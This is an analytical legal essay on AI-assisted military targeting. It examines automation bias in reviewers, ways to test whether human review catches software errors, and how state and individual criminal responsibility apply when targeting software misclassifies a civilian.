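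Kahn and her co-authors suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT appeared in the three years between the surveys and made many people familiar with AI's mistakes, though the researchers doubt that this changed the average person's understanding much.

The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers told them the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they told them it was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but an army that exaggerates how well it has tested its software could make its reviewers less critical.

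Kahn and her co-authors also report algorithm aversion in about 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the comparison group's. These figures probably greatly overstate distrust, because they seem to include everyone who received correct advice and kept their first answer. The advice was correct in only about half the rounds, so a 44% rate of distrust would mean that the cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Most of them had probably already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and her co-authors note that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

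*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, provides better evidence of aversion. They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

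The result seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. But the study compared trust in software with trust in human officers, and a reviewer who trusts officers too much could trust software slightly less and still miss most of the software's mistakes. A lower approval rate also does not show that the participants rejected the right recommendations.

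In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian team (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) asked participants whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. The labels made no significant difference to their choices in fairly simple situations, where participants felt confident in what they could see. The team concludes that some of the worry about such software is premature and some of the optimism may be unfounded.

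People can also die when reviewers wrongly distrust software. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and her co-authors, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favour of their own mistaken judgement. A rule that simply encouraged reviewers to disagree with software would make such mistakes more likely.

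### What carries over to targeting

The difference between Holbrook's participants and the cadets is probably due in large part to whether they could check the advice. The cadets had a picture and a guide that settled the answer, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory. (The percentages are not directly comparable, because Kahn's team also counted rounds in which the wrong advice matched a cadet's own mistake, but this can explain only a small part of the gap.)

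Reviewing a person's status is usually more like Holbrook's task in this respect. No visible feature shows whether a taxi driver has a continuous combat function, whereas the shape of a wing can show whose aircraft it is. The analyst may therefore defer to the software more readily than the cadets did, unless somebody gives her other evidence.

Other research suggests that professional analysts may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it. The evidence was much weaker, or absent, when experts did a task that matched their real work. Intelligence analysts are experts, and they know that lives depend on their decisions.

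But analysts also make many more decisions than the participants did. The cadets judged ten aircraft and Holbrook's participants judged twelve images, whereas an analyst who spends twenty seconds on each name gets through 1,440 in an eight-hour day. The participants also had no superior waiting for targets and no fear of letting a real attacker go. An analyst may never learn whether the people she approved as targets were fighters, so she has little chance to discover that she trusts the software too much.

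More accurate software could make the review worse. Kahn and her co-authors cite earlier research in which people made more errors of automation bias with software that was consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 flags are wrong and reviewers catch half of them, leaving 50 errors. Engineers then reduce the wrong flags to 20, but reviewers now trust the software so much that they catch none. Someone who judges by results would call the drop from 50 errors to 20 progress, but someone who thinks the law requires a person to judge each target would say the army has stopped complying, even though an officer still approves every entry.

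It is less clear whether explanations help. In the Israeli study, explanations made participants less averse to the system and more thoughtful in evaluating its recommendations. But Kahn and her co-authors cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. The most effective designs made people think critically about the output and verify it independently. A message saying that the driver "regularly contacts three known members" might lead an analyst to ask how he is connected to them, or it might persuade her that the software is right.

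### Testing whether a review is adequate

Governments have begun to mention automation bias in international texts. The US-led Political Declaration calls for training that reduces the risk of this bias, and a May 2025 draft from the expert group on autonomous weapons called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. Neither text specifies how to tell whether a review catches errors.

A *minimum time* for each name would be the simplest rule to enforce, because the software can record it. An analyst could defeat it by leaving an entry open without reading it, and a fixed time doesn't suit cases that differ in difficulty. But a minimum would limit how many names an army could approve, even if the analysts used their time badly. At twenty seconds each, a hundred analysts can approve 144,000 names in an eight-hour day, and at ten minutes each they can approve 4,800. An army with a long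 list would have to hire more analysts or decide whose cases mattered most. A recorded minimum would also help settle disputes such as the one over Gaza, where Kahn and her co-authors think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong.

Two reviewers can help a lot if they are independent. Suppose two analysts each reject half of the wrong flags and 5% of the right ones, and a name stays on the list only if both approve it. If their mistakes are independent, only about 3,560 wrong flags remain, and 85% of the remaining flags are right. If both read the same screen and make the same mistakes, 7,125 wrong flags remain, the same as with one analyst. Each may also take less care because she expects the other to catch any errors. The EU's rule on biometric identification is meant to prevent this by requiring separate verification, but an army would probably also need to give the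 analysts different evidence and keep each from seeing the other's answer first.

*Written reasons* could show whether the reviewer asked the legal question. "He drove four armed men to an ambush on 3 May" describes conduct that a lawyer can evaluate, while "high score, several suspicious contacts" only repeats the software's output. Analysts may copy the same sentence into hundreds of entries or choose it from a menu. If software drafts the reasons, a reviewer who signs them has approved two machine outputs instead of one. Reasons are therefore most useful if they must cite a fact about the person that the software did not supply and someone later checks a sample of those facts.

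*Measured rejection rates* are harder to fake with words but easy to misread. A perfect reviewer of the invented list would reject 39% of the names, while the careful team rejects 22% and the cursory team 4%. But an analyst who rejected 22% at random would look just as thorough as the careful team, even though the share of correct flags among the remaining names would still be 61%. If her commander demanded a rejection rate of 20%, she could meet the target without reading anything. The right rate also depends on how many flags are wrong, which the army does not know exactly. A low rate is therefore best treated as a warning that the review may have been cursory.

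*Hidden test cases* come closest to measuring whether a review changes outcomes. The army would add records to the list for people whose status it already knew, then check how the analysts handled them. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. With 200 test records of non-members, the careful team should reject about 100 and the cursory team about 20. Adding records of known members would identify analysts who reject too many correct flags, including any who reject names at random.

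Suitable test cases are hard to find. The army needs to know each person's status from a source other than the software or the analysts it is testing, and the people whose status is easiest to know may also be the easiest to recognise. An army could inflate its analysts' results by using obvious civilians, such as elderly doctors. A serious test would use the kinds of people the software misidentifies, such as displaced people, rescue workers and brothers who share a phone. Somebody outside the targeting staff should choose the records. The records should be fictitious or come off the list before any attack, since a failed test could otherwise kill a real person.

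An army may prefer not to run such a test, because if it learned that its analysts catch only a tenth of the planted errors and changed nothing, it could hardly claim to be doing everything feasible to verify its targets. But failing to run the test may itself breach the duty to verify if the test is feasible and likely to reveal weaknesses the army can correct. On Wolf's reading, that duty applies at every stage of targeting.

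## State responsibility for a wrong status

When an army kills a civilian whom its software had listed as a fighter, the State may have broken international law even if no individual has committed a crime. Under the standard test in the International Law Commission's (2001) articles on State responsibility, a State commits an *internationally wrongful act* when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. *Attribution* means legally treating conduct as the State's own.

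The International Law Commission's commentary (2007) adds that there is no general requirement of fault or damage. Whether a State must act intentionally or cause harm to be in breach depends on the obligation. Writers on autonomous weapons have argued a great deal about attribution, but when a person is given the wrong status, breach is usually the harder element to establish.

### Whether a machine's output is an act of the State

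Under Article 4 of the Commission's articles, the conduct of any State organ, including a soldier of any rank, is an act of the State. Additional Protocol I also makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", including acts against orders. If a directive requires analysts to examine every name independently and one of them doesn't, the State cannot escape responsibility by pointing to the directive.

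However, software is not a person, and the Commission wrote that an act of the State must involve human conduct. Lewis and Sweeney warn that if nobody could trace a use of AI to people acting for the State, there might be a "responsibility gap", with nothing to attribute to the State. A few scholars go further and would not attribute a fully autonomous machine's conduct to a State that lacked direct and effective control over it.

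Other papers treat the machine as equipment. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that if a State's own organ fields a system, the conduct is the State's "irrespective of what executed the individual action". *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) also relies on Article 4, and rejects Article 8 as the basis for attribution. Article 8 covers people outside the State's organs who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice had to consider control when Nicaragua claimed that the United States was responsible for everything done by the contras, a rebel force it supported. An army's drone is its own equipment, so attribution does not depend on how much control the army has after launch, just as it does not depend on a gunner's control over a shell after firing it.

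Suppose the invented army connects its scoring software directly to armed drones. A general adopts the system in January, a colonel sets the cut-off and a technician switches it on. In March, bombing forces a taxi driver to move house twice. His score rises above the cut-off, and a drone kills him without anyone in the army ever having heard of him.

On the equipment view, the strike is the army's act and therefore the State's. The other view gives the same result, because the general, the colonel and the technician are all organs of the State and their decisions led to the strike. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, attributes responsibility to the State in this way, through the commander who decides to use the weapon. The Commission requires only that an event be "sufficiently connected" to the State's conduct, which can be an omission.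 In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, for example, Albania was responsible for damage to British warships because it must have known about the mines in its waters and gave no warning. The Court did not need to determine who had laid the mines.

The two views can still lead to different results, because the State's act is different under each. If the act is the March strike, a court can ask whether the State attacked a civilian. If it is the January decision to use the system, the court will ask what the general and the colonel could have foreseen at that time. The State has a better chance of defending itself in the second case.

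The difference would be greatest if nobody had decided to use the system. Suppose engineers are testing the software on live data and a wrong setting sends its list to the drones. The engineers were careless, but they did not plan or decide upon an attack, so it is unclear whether they breached Article 57. The State's responsibility would therefore be in doubt, even though the engineers' conduct was attributable to it.

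Pacholska proposes changing the law to treat a fully autonomous weapon as an "agent" of the State, so that its conduct would be attributable to the State as an organ's is. International law has no general rule that makes States responsible for their inanimate objects, only special regimes for things such as space objects. She thinks it would be unfair to make State responsibility depend on the wrongdoing of a commander who used a properly reviewed weapon that then malfunctioned. Her proposal covers only weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, which she says do not yet exist. The engineers' accident could happen with much simpler software, which the proposal would not cover.

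Private companies and allies complicate attribution more than autonomy does. When a company's employees run the software for an army, their conduct is attributable to the State if the law empowers them to exercise governmental authority, or if they act on the State's instructions or under its direction or control. Either way, the State is responsible for its army's attacks on people the company lists. An ally that supplies phone records may be responsible for assisting if it knows the circumstances of the wrongful act and the act would also be unlawful if the ally committed it.

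### Whether a reasonable mistake is a breach

Some obligations are *duties of result*, which a State breaches if it fails to bring about or avoid a certain outcome, however hard it tried. Others are *duties of care*, which it breaches by making too little effort, even if nobody is harmed. The duty to verify targets is a duty of care, but lawyers disagree about whether the prohibition on attacking civilians is a duty of result.

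To illustrate the problem, Pacholska describes an automated system that guards a military base. Villagers flee an armed group at night, carrying machetes for protection, and walk towards the base. The system identifies them as a possible threat, and they do not respond to lights and audio warnings. The commander asks human sentries to look. They wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile, and he authorises fire. Pacholska assumes that no further precaution was feasible.

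On one reading, a State that attacks civilians by mistake has broken the law, because the rule in Additional Protocol I against making civilians the object of attack does not mention intent, although the Protocol requires wilfulness for the corresponding war crime. On the other reading, making civilians the object of attack implies some intention to attack civilians, so a State that makes an honest and reasonable mistake about their status does not breach the rule.

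Pacholska finds modest support for the second reading and considers it defensible. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken positions that include an element of intent. In her view, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission also did so in 2005, as did the High Court in London in a 2017 case about arms exports to Saudi Arabia.

The case law is thin. The passage Pacholska quotes from the Claims Commission concerns shelling that destroyed civilian property, which can happen without anyone mistaking the property for a target. The High Court was reviewing export licences, and she concedes that its remark was arguably not necessary to its decision. Some scholars also point out that States often compensate victims of mistakes *ex gratia*, without admitting legal responsibility. Pacholska calls this argument feeble, because States make such payments for obvious violations too.

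If distinction is a duty of result, the villagers' families need to prove only that the State attacked the villagers and that the villagers were civilians. If reasonable mistakes are excused, the outcome also depends on what the army knew and which checks it made, and the army holds most of that evidence. But under a strict duty of result, an army that could not have done better would be in breach just like one that made no checks. A State could reduce this unfairness by paying compensation for reasonable mistakes without treating them as violations, though the families would have no right to a voluntary payment.

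### Known defects, poor data and omitted checks

The second reading excuses only reasonable mistakes, so the source of the error can determine whether there was a breach. In each of the following cases, the army attacks a civilian whom it believes to be a fighter.

| Source of the error | If reasonable mistakes are excused | If distinction is a duty of result | Duty to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy planted false phone records, which no feasible check would have exposed | No breach | Breach | No breach |
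| The army knew that the software confused displaced people with fighters and did nothing about it | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| The data was out of date and the army could easily have updated it | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| An analyst omitted a feasible check that would have given the same wrong answer | Unclear | Breach | Breach |

The last case resembles a variant of Pacholska's example in which the guard system fires at the villagers without asking anyone to confirm the threat. She concludes that the State has breached both the duty to take precautions and the principle of distinction. She is right about precautions, since the sentries were available to check. The breach of distinction is less certain under a rule that excuses reasonable mistakes, because the sentries in the other variant did check and still made the same mistake.

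When only some officials know of a defect, it is unclear whose knowledge counts as the State's. Suppose an internal check finds that 10% of the names on a list are wrong, and the army then attacks 1,000 people on it. Each officer who approves a strike may honestly believe that his target is a fighter, but the engineers know that about 100 of the 1,000 are probably not. International law treats the State as a single legal person, so it seems wrong for the State to rely on its officers' ignorance of something its engineers knew. However, the Commission states the single-person principle for attribution, and it is not settled whether a court would also combine the knowledge of different officials.

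The strike on the school in Iran would raise the same question, if the reports are right that the US government knew the building had become a school but the planners did not. The duty of care gives an easier answer in that case, because an army has to organise its intelligence so that decisive facts reach the people who choose targets. If it fails to, a claimant can rely on that failure without proving that any one person knew everything.

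A State might instead blame a technical fault. Under Article 23 of the Commission's articles, *force majeure* excuses conduct if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the State's control made it materially impossible to comply. Pacholska notes that a mechanical malfunction usually counts, such as a failure in a missile's steering, but distinguishes this from a design fault. A wrong classification rarely fits Article 23, because the software may have been working as designed and the army could have complied by not attacking. The excuse is also unavailable to a State that helped cause the situation or assumed the risk of it, such as one whose army knowingly uses software with a high error rate.

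### Reviewing the software before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires States that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A State that skips this review breaches Article 36 even if the software never harms anyone. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin also discusses a State's responsibility for failing to ensure, while developing or acquiring a system, that it complies with the law.

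Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that software that only recommends targets can be a *means of warfare*, which is equipment that directly affects an armed force's offensive capability without being a weapon itself. In his view, Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" qualify because they help staff find people and buildings to attack, even though people make the final decisions. He does not include software that helps a warship navigate.

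Klonowska (2022), in *Article 36*, proposes that the duty to review should apply only to items that meet four criteria. An item must challenge the application of IHL, be integral to military decision-making, significantly affect operations and contribute to critical offensive capabilities. The hypothetical scoring software would meet all four. Interpreting Article 36 to cover such software is more sensible, since a State could otherwise avoid the review by having an officer pass the software's results to the aircraft.

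The practical effect is smaller than this suggests. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but both review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy, denies that Article 36 is customary law and reviews only "weapons or weapon systems". Buchan reports that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews, although more than 170 have joined the Protocol. He derives a narrower duty from Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, which requires States to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. This duty would bind every State, but it would require a review only before use, and only for compliance with IHL.

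A review also has to deal with software that its developers cannot fully explain. Buchan warns that good test results may reflect "more luck than judgement" if nobody knows why the system produced them. A reviewer may therefore need to impose conditions, such as limiting the software to stable environments. A suitable condition for the invented army would be to stop using the software once bombing displaces a large part of the population.

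Buchan thinks a material change makes a system "new" again, while minor changes do not require another review. Retraining the software on a different list of names could be a material change, and so could moving the cut-off. In the invented region, the loose setting raised the share of wrong flags from 39% to 66%, although an engineer might regard it as an ordinary adjustment. An army that reviewed the software only at the stricter setting would know little about whether using it at the loose setting was legal.

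### Investigating a wrong status

The Geneva Conventions require States to search for people suspected of grave breaches, such as wilful killing, and customary law requires them to investigate suspected war crimes more generally. These duties concern crimes, and an honest mistake about a person's status is usually not one. An army could therefore decide at the outset that a death was an accident and never find out whether its mistake was reasonable.

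Human rights law can also require a state to investigate deaths. In 2009, a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that insurgents had seized, and it killed civilians who had gathered around them. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths and had done so adequately. The colonel had relied on an informant who said that only insurgents were present. If he had relied on software instead, investigators would have had to examine what he believed, how the software reached its result, and what he knew about its errors.

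The United Kingdom told a 2019 meeting on autonomous weapons that processes for investigating violations were already in place. Those processes may work well when a soldier disobeys an order, but they could miss a defective system when everyone follows the procedure, because an investigator who examines one strike at a time will find an approved list and a properly completed form. If the software listed the taxi driver because he had moved house, investigators should also look for other displaced people on the list, some of whom may still be alive.

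### Reparation

A responsible State must stop a continuing violation and make full reparation for the injury. Reparation can be restitution (restoring the earlier situation), compensation or satisfaction (such as an apology). Restitution is impossible when someone has been killed, so compensation is usually the main remedy. Additional Protocol I also makes a party that violates it liable to pay compensation "if the case demands".

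Reparation can be hard to obtain. States traditionally bring these claims against each other, and individuals often have no international court to go to. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission was a rare body with a mandate to decide whether States had violated IHL, and it existed only because both governments agreed to it. A family may receive only an ex gratia payment, which can help them but does not settle whether the person attacked was a lawful target.

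When software is used, correcting the dead driver's record is also important. If the army's database still lists him as a confirmed fighter, the software may give his widow and brothers higher scores because they used to phone him. Paying the family without correcting the record could leave them in danger.

### The records an outsider would need

To establish a breach, a court or an independent investigator would need to reconstruct what the army knew when it attacked. For a status that software helped to determine, the main records would be:

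- the **version of the model** and the cut-off in force that day, since a later version may give the same person a different score
- the **inputs**, meaning the data about him that the software used and when the army collected it
- the **score**, and what else appeared on the reviewer's screen
- the **reviewer's identity** and authority, how long the review took and what other evidence the reviewer opened
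- the **reasons** for accepting the classification, written before the attack.

The outsider would also need the legal review and the results of any tests, because the records of one strike cannot show that the army knew about a general defect. IHL treaties do not expressly require an army to keep targeting records in this form. But without them, an army could hardly investigate its own mistakes properly and would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible to verify a target.

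An expert who had the model and the inputs could learn something about what affected a score, even if nobody could fully explain the software. She could remove the driver's two changes of address from his data and run the model again. If his score fell below the cut-off, the moves had put him above it. She could then repeat the test for other displaced people.

An outsider normally has neither the model nor the data. Deeks calls this combination of technical opacity and official secrecy the "double black box", a term Lewis also uses. Each makes the other harder to overcome. Outsiders can often test an opaque commercial system by varying the inputs and comparing the results, but an army will not let them do this with its targeting software. Anyone can understand a leaked order to bomb a house, but a leaked score of 84 would reveal very little without the model, the inputs and the error rate.

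The State's own lawyers may have the evidence that outsiders lack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that a State could meet every evidentiary requirement for attribution internally while disclosing nothing at home. The same could happen with proof of a breach. States also tend to conduct Article 36 reviews in secret, for security reasons that Buchan accepts as legitimate. France has recommended that States exchange information about their review procedures. This would help them improve the reviews, but it would not show a family why the software had chosen their relative. An independent inspector with security clearance could examine individual cases without publishing the software's features, provided the army had kept the records.

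A court can sometimes draw conclusions without direct proof. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of its territory. A claimant could argue by analogy that a State has exclusive control of its targeting software. If an army had killed many displaced civilians whose only similarity to fighters was that they moved often, a court might infer that the army's software had misclassified them as fighters. But when Britain refused in the same case to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy, the Court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal.

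## Criminal responsibility of individuals

A State can owe reparation for the taxi driver's death even if nobody committed a crime in causing it. A criminal court tries people individually, and for this kind of war crime a prosecutor has to prove what the accused knew and intended. Several people contributed to the driver's death, and perhaps none of them wanted to kill a civilian.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries war crimes under its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*. It has jurisdiction only over natural persons, so it cannot try a State, a company or a program.

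### Intent, knowledge and mistakes

Under the Rome Statute, it is a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities. The prosecutor has to prove that the accused directed an attack, that its object was such civilians, and that the accused intended them to be its object. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone was hurt. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike*, contrasts this with Additional Protocol I, which makes an attack on civilians a grave breach only if it causes death or serious injury. Intentionally firing a missile at a civilian driver and missing could therefore be a crime before the ICC but not a grave breach of the Protocol.

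Article 30 defines the mental element. A person intends her *conduct* if she means to engage in it. She intends a *consequence* if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". She *knows* of a circumstance if she is aware that it exists. On this wording, being aware that a man may be a civilian is not enough.

This definition is hard to apply to a target list with a known error rate. If a commander attacks 1,000 people on a list, knowing that 39% of its entries are wrong, she can be practically certain that she will attack about 390 civilians, although she cannot say which of the 1,000 they are. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considers it undisputed that intent covers a person who is practically certain that an attack will strike civilians. But in its 2014 judgment against Germain Katanga,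 a Congolese militia leader, the ICC treated the object of the attack as part of the conduct, according to an extract published by Case Matrix Network, a legal database. On that reading, the commander is guilty only if she meant to attack civilians, and she can argue that she did not, because she would have preferred a list without them.

No court appears to have decided whether near-certainty about a group amounts to intent towards each of its members. Article 22 would help the commander, because it requires judges to construe crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

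A mistake of fact excludes responsibility under Article 32 only if it negates the mental element. An officer who honestly believes that the driver is a fighter does not intend to attack a civilian, so his mistake is a complete defence even if it was careless. He can therefore escape conviction for a mistake so unreasonable that his State would be responsible for it. Carelessness matters only as evidence, since judges may not believe an officer who claims to have missed something obvious.

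Mistakes about the law are less likely to help a defendant. An officer might know that a man is only an armed group's accountant but attack him believing that the law allows it. If the ICRC's definition of membership is right, the accountant is a civilian, and the officer knew every fact that made him one. Under Article 32, a mistake about whether an act is a crime is no defence unless it also negates the mental element. But the officer could point out that States disagree about the definition, and the rule on ambiguity would make a conviction unlikely.

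### The broader standard of the Yugoslavia tribunal

Additional Protocol I requires that the attacker act "wilfully". In 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted this word when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. It held that wilfulness includes *recklessness* (roughly, knowingly taking an unjustified risk) but not negligence. As Gaeta reads the judgment, the attacker must intend the attack itself but need only be reckless about whether the people attacked are civilians. If their status was in doubt, the tribunal asked whether a reasonable person could have believed they were combatants. A Bosnian court took the same approach in 2009.

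The ICC has not followed it. Bo notes that the Rome Statute excludes recklessness and that lawyers disagree about *dolus eventualis*, a continental European legal concept that covers someone who foresees a possible result and accepts it.

The choice between these standards determines the outcome of many cases in which an officer relies on a score. In the following table, the officer orders a planned strike that kills the driver, a civilian.

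| What the officer knew | ICC | Yugoslavia tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was a civilian | Guilty | Guilty |
| 39% of the software's flags were wrong, and there was time to check this one | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Nothing about the error rate, because she never asked | Probably not guilty | Unclear, since negligence is not enough but her belief may have been one no reasonable person could hold |
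| Every feasible check suggested that he was a fighter | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The second row matters most for target lists, because an army that tests its software will have officers who know it is often wrong. The ICC's standard treats such an officer much like one who made an unavoidable mistake.

Other charges would not help the prosecutor much. Bo points out that neither treaty makes it a crime to fail to verify a target. The ICC can punish a disproportionate attack only in a war between States, so that charge is unavailable when an army is fighting an armed group. Neither treaty has a separate crime of attacking without distinguishing fighters from civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal treated such attacks as attacks on civilians, and according to Bo the ICC did the same more recently in its case against the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda. Gaeta doubts that the ICC's rules allow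 this when nobody intended to attack civilians.

### Who could be guilty of one wrongful strike

Suppose the army kills the driver after the following events. A labeller recorded several taxi drivers as confirmed members of the group because they had driven members around. The developer found in tests that 39% of the software's flags were wrong and that most of the people wrongly flagged were displaced. He told the colonel, who did not change the cut-off. A general ordered analysts to spend twenty seconds on each name, and a legal adviser approved the procedure. Neither asked about errors. An analyst checked that the driver was male and approved his entry, and the general ordered the strike.

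| Person | Possible basis of liability | Hardest element to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Data labeller | Aiding a crime | That she acted for the purpose of facilitating one |
| Developer | Aiding a crime | The same purpose, and sometimes a link between his work and the war |
| Colonel who set the cut-off | Direct commission | Intent to attack civilians |
| Analyst | Direct commission, or aiding | Intent, because she thought the driver was a fighter |
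| General who set the pace | Direct commission, or command responsibility | Her own intent, or a crime committed by a subordinate |
| Legal adviser | Aiding a crime | That he acted for the purpose of facilitating one |

The ICC would probably convict none of them on these facts. Small changes to the facts would alter this outcome and show what each form of liability is for.

The *labeller* was careless about people she had never met, and the driver was not among those she labelled. But suppose she had a grudge against a neighbour, knew he was a civilian, and entered him as a fighter so that the army would kill him. She could then be guilty of committing the crime through other people. Article 25 allows this even if those people are innocent, so she could be guilty even though the analyst, the general and the pilot all believed the entry.

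The *developer* warned the colonel, which makes it hard to argue that he wanted civilians to die. A war crime must also have a connection with an armed conflict. Gaeta argues that programmers usually work in peacetime without a particular war in mind, so in principle they cannot be responsible for war crimes that result from a system's failure. She cites Bo's contrary view that programmers keep some control over a weapon after its activation, and could be responsible if they were able to foresee the risk of a crime. In the invented case, the developer was working for an army already at war, which makes the connection easier to prove.

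Thomas Weigend, a German criminal lawyer quoted in the Turkish news report *Yapay zeka destekli hedef belirlemede savaş suçu sorumluluğu insanlarda kalıyor*, said that a prosecutor could charge developers who hand over a system they know to be uncontrollable and likely to cause great harm. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices* (2026) considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable as accomplices under the Rome Statute. The main obstacle is the requirement that an accomplice act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, since a company can say that its purpose was to earn money. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only that accomplices knew they were assisting a crime. An ICC prosecutor could also charge a provider with contributing to a group's crime while knowing the group's intention, but would first have to prove that the group had a criminal purpose.

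The *colonel* knew the most about the danger. She only set a cut-off, but that may count as directing an attack. Gaeta notes that "directing" an attack seems to include every step in deciding on it, whereas "making" or "launching" one seems limited to the use of violence. The ICC could accept that the colonel helped to direct the attack and still acquit her for lack of intent. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, she would be the easiest of the six to convict, at least if the court also accepted that she had taken part in the attack.

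The *analyst* is closest to the decision about the driver but had the least chance to get it right. She could argue that she was following orders, but Article 33 allows this defence only if she was legally obliged to obey, she did not know the order was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. An order to work quickly probably meets these conditions, while an order to approve every name regardless of the evidence might not. Usually she would not need the defence, because her belief that the driver was a fighter already negates intent.

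If she were instead watching an autonomous weapon and failed to stop it, the prosecutor would be accusing her of an omission. Bo explains that most national legal systems can punish an omission as if it were an act when the accused had a duty to prevent the harm, and Additional Protocol I requires States to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about the effect of the deletion. A court would also have to decide whether she had enough time to intervene.

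The *general* is not liable under Article 28 if the colonel and the analyst lacked intent. Article 28 makes a commander liable for her forces' crimes if she knew or "should have known" about them and failed to take reasonable measures, and if the crimes resulted from her failure to control her forces properly. This is close to a negligence standard, but it applies only if her forces committed a crime. Without intent, neither the colonel nor the analyst committed the crime, and the software is not one of her forces.

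Suppose instead that the analyst knew the driver was a civilian and approved him as a target to meet the general's quota. The analyst would be guilty, and the general could be guilty too if she should have known that her quota was producing such approvals. Command responsibility can therefore apply when a subordinate acts criminally, but not when everyone below the commander is merely careless or badly informed. The general could also become directly liable if she kept ordering strikes from the same list despite repeated reports of dead civilians, since a court could eventually infer that she meant to attack whoever was on it.

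The *legal adviser* gave poor advice, which is not a crime in itself. His position would be much worse if he had known a target was a civilian and written a false justification so that the strike could go ahead. Like the labeller and the developer, he can be guilty of aiding only if somebody else committed or attempted the crime.

### The responsibility gap

According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. Matthias was writing about machines that learn as they operate. In Gaeta's summary, he argues that such machines have to make mistakes because they learn by interacting with their surroundings, and that nobody can fairly be held responsible for those mistakes because developers and users cannot predict them. He concludes that society must either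 accept harm for which nobody is responsible or give up the machines and their benefits.

Sparrow considered who could be held responsible for a war crime committed by a weapon that makes its own choices. The programmers could not predict its choices, and they may have warned the army of this. The commander did not choose the target. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nothing done to it would count as punishment. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

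His argument is about weapons that select targets without a person, but a similar problem arises when a person makes the final decision. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, includes conduct by "a human relying on an algorithm" in the responsibility gap, because that person may lack the state of mind the crime requires.

The driver's case only partly fits Matthias's argument, because the errors were predictable. The developer had measured them and knew who was most likely to suffer from them. Nobody could have predicted that the software would misidentify this particular man, but the colonel did not need to predict that to know she was taking a serious risk with people like him. The lack of a guilty person here is due less to the software's unpredictability than to a rule that requires intent and an organisation that splits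 the relevant knowledge between different people.

### Replies to the argument

Many people reply that commanders are responsible for their decision to use the system, in line with the 2019 guiding principle that humans retain responsibility. Gaeta strengthens this reply by arguing that the person who uses an autonomous weapon in an attack performs the criminal act, even if an algorithm selects the target or the weapon malfunctions. She compares this to a conventional weapon going astray, when nobody doubts that the person who fired it carried out the attack.

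Even when it is clear who acted, the prosecutor still has to prove intent. Sometimes the choice of where to send the weapon will be enough to prove it. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a *New York Times* investigation cited in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit*, operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then selected a specific target, believed to be propane tanks. If the operators knew that only civilians were there, it would hardly matter that software chose the exact point of impact. A commander who sends a drone after a supposed fighter can much more easily claim a mistake.

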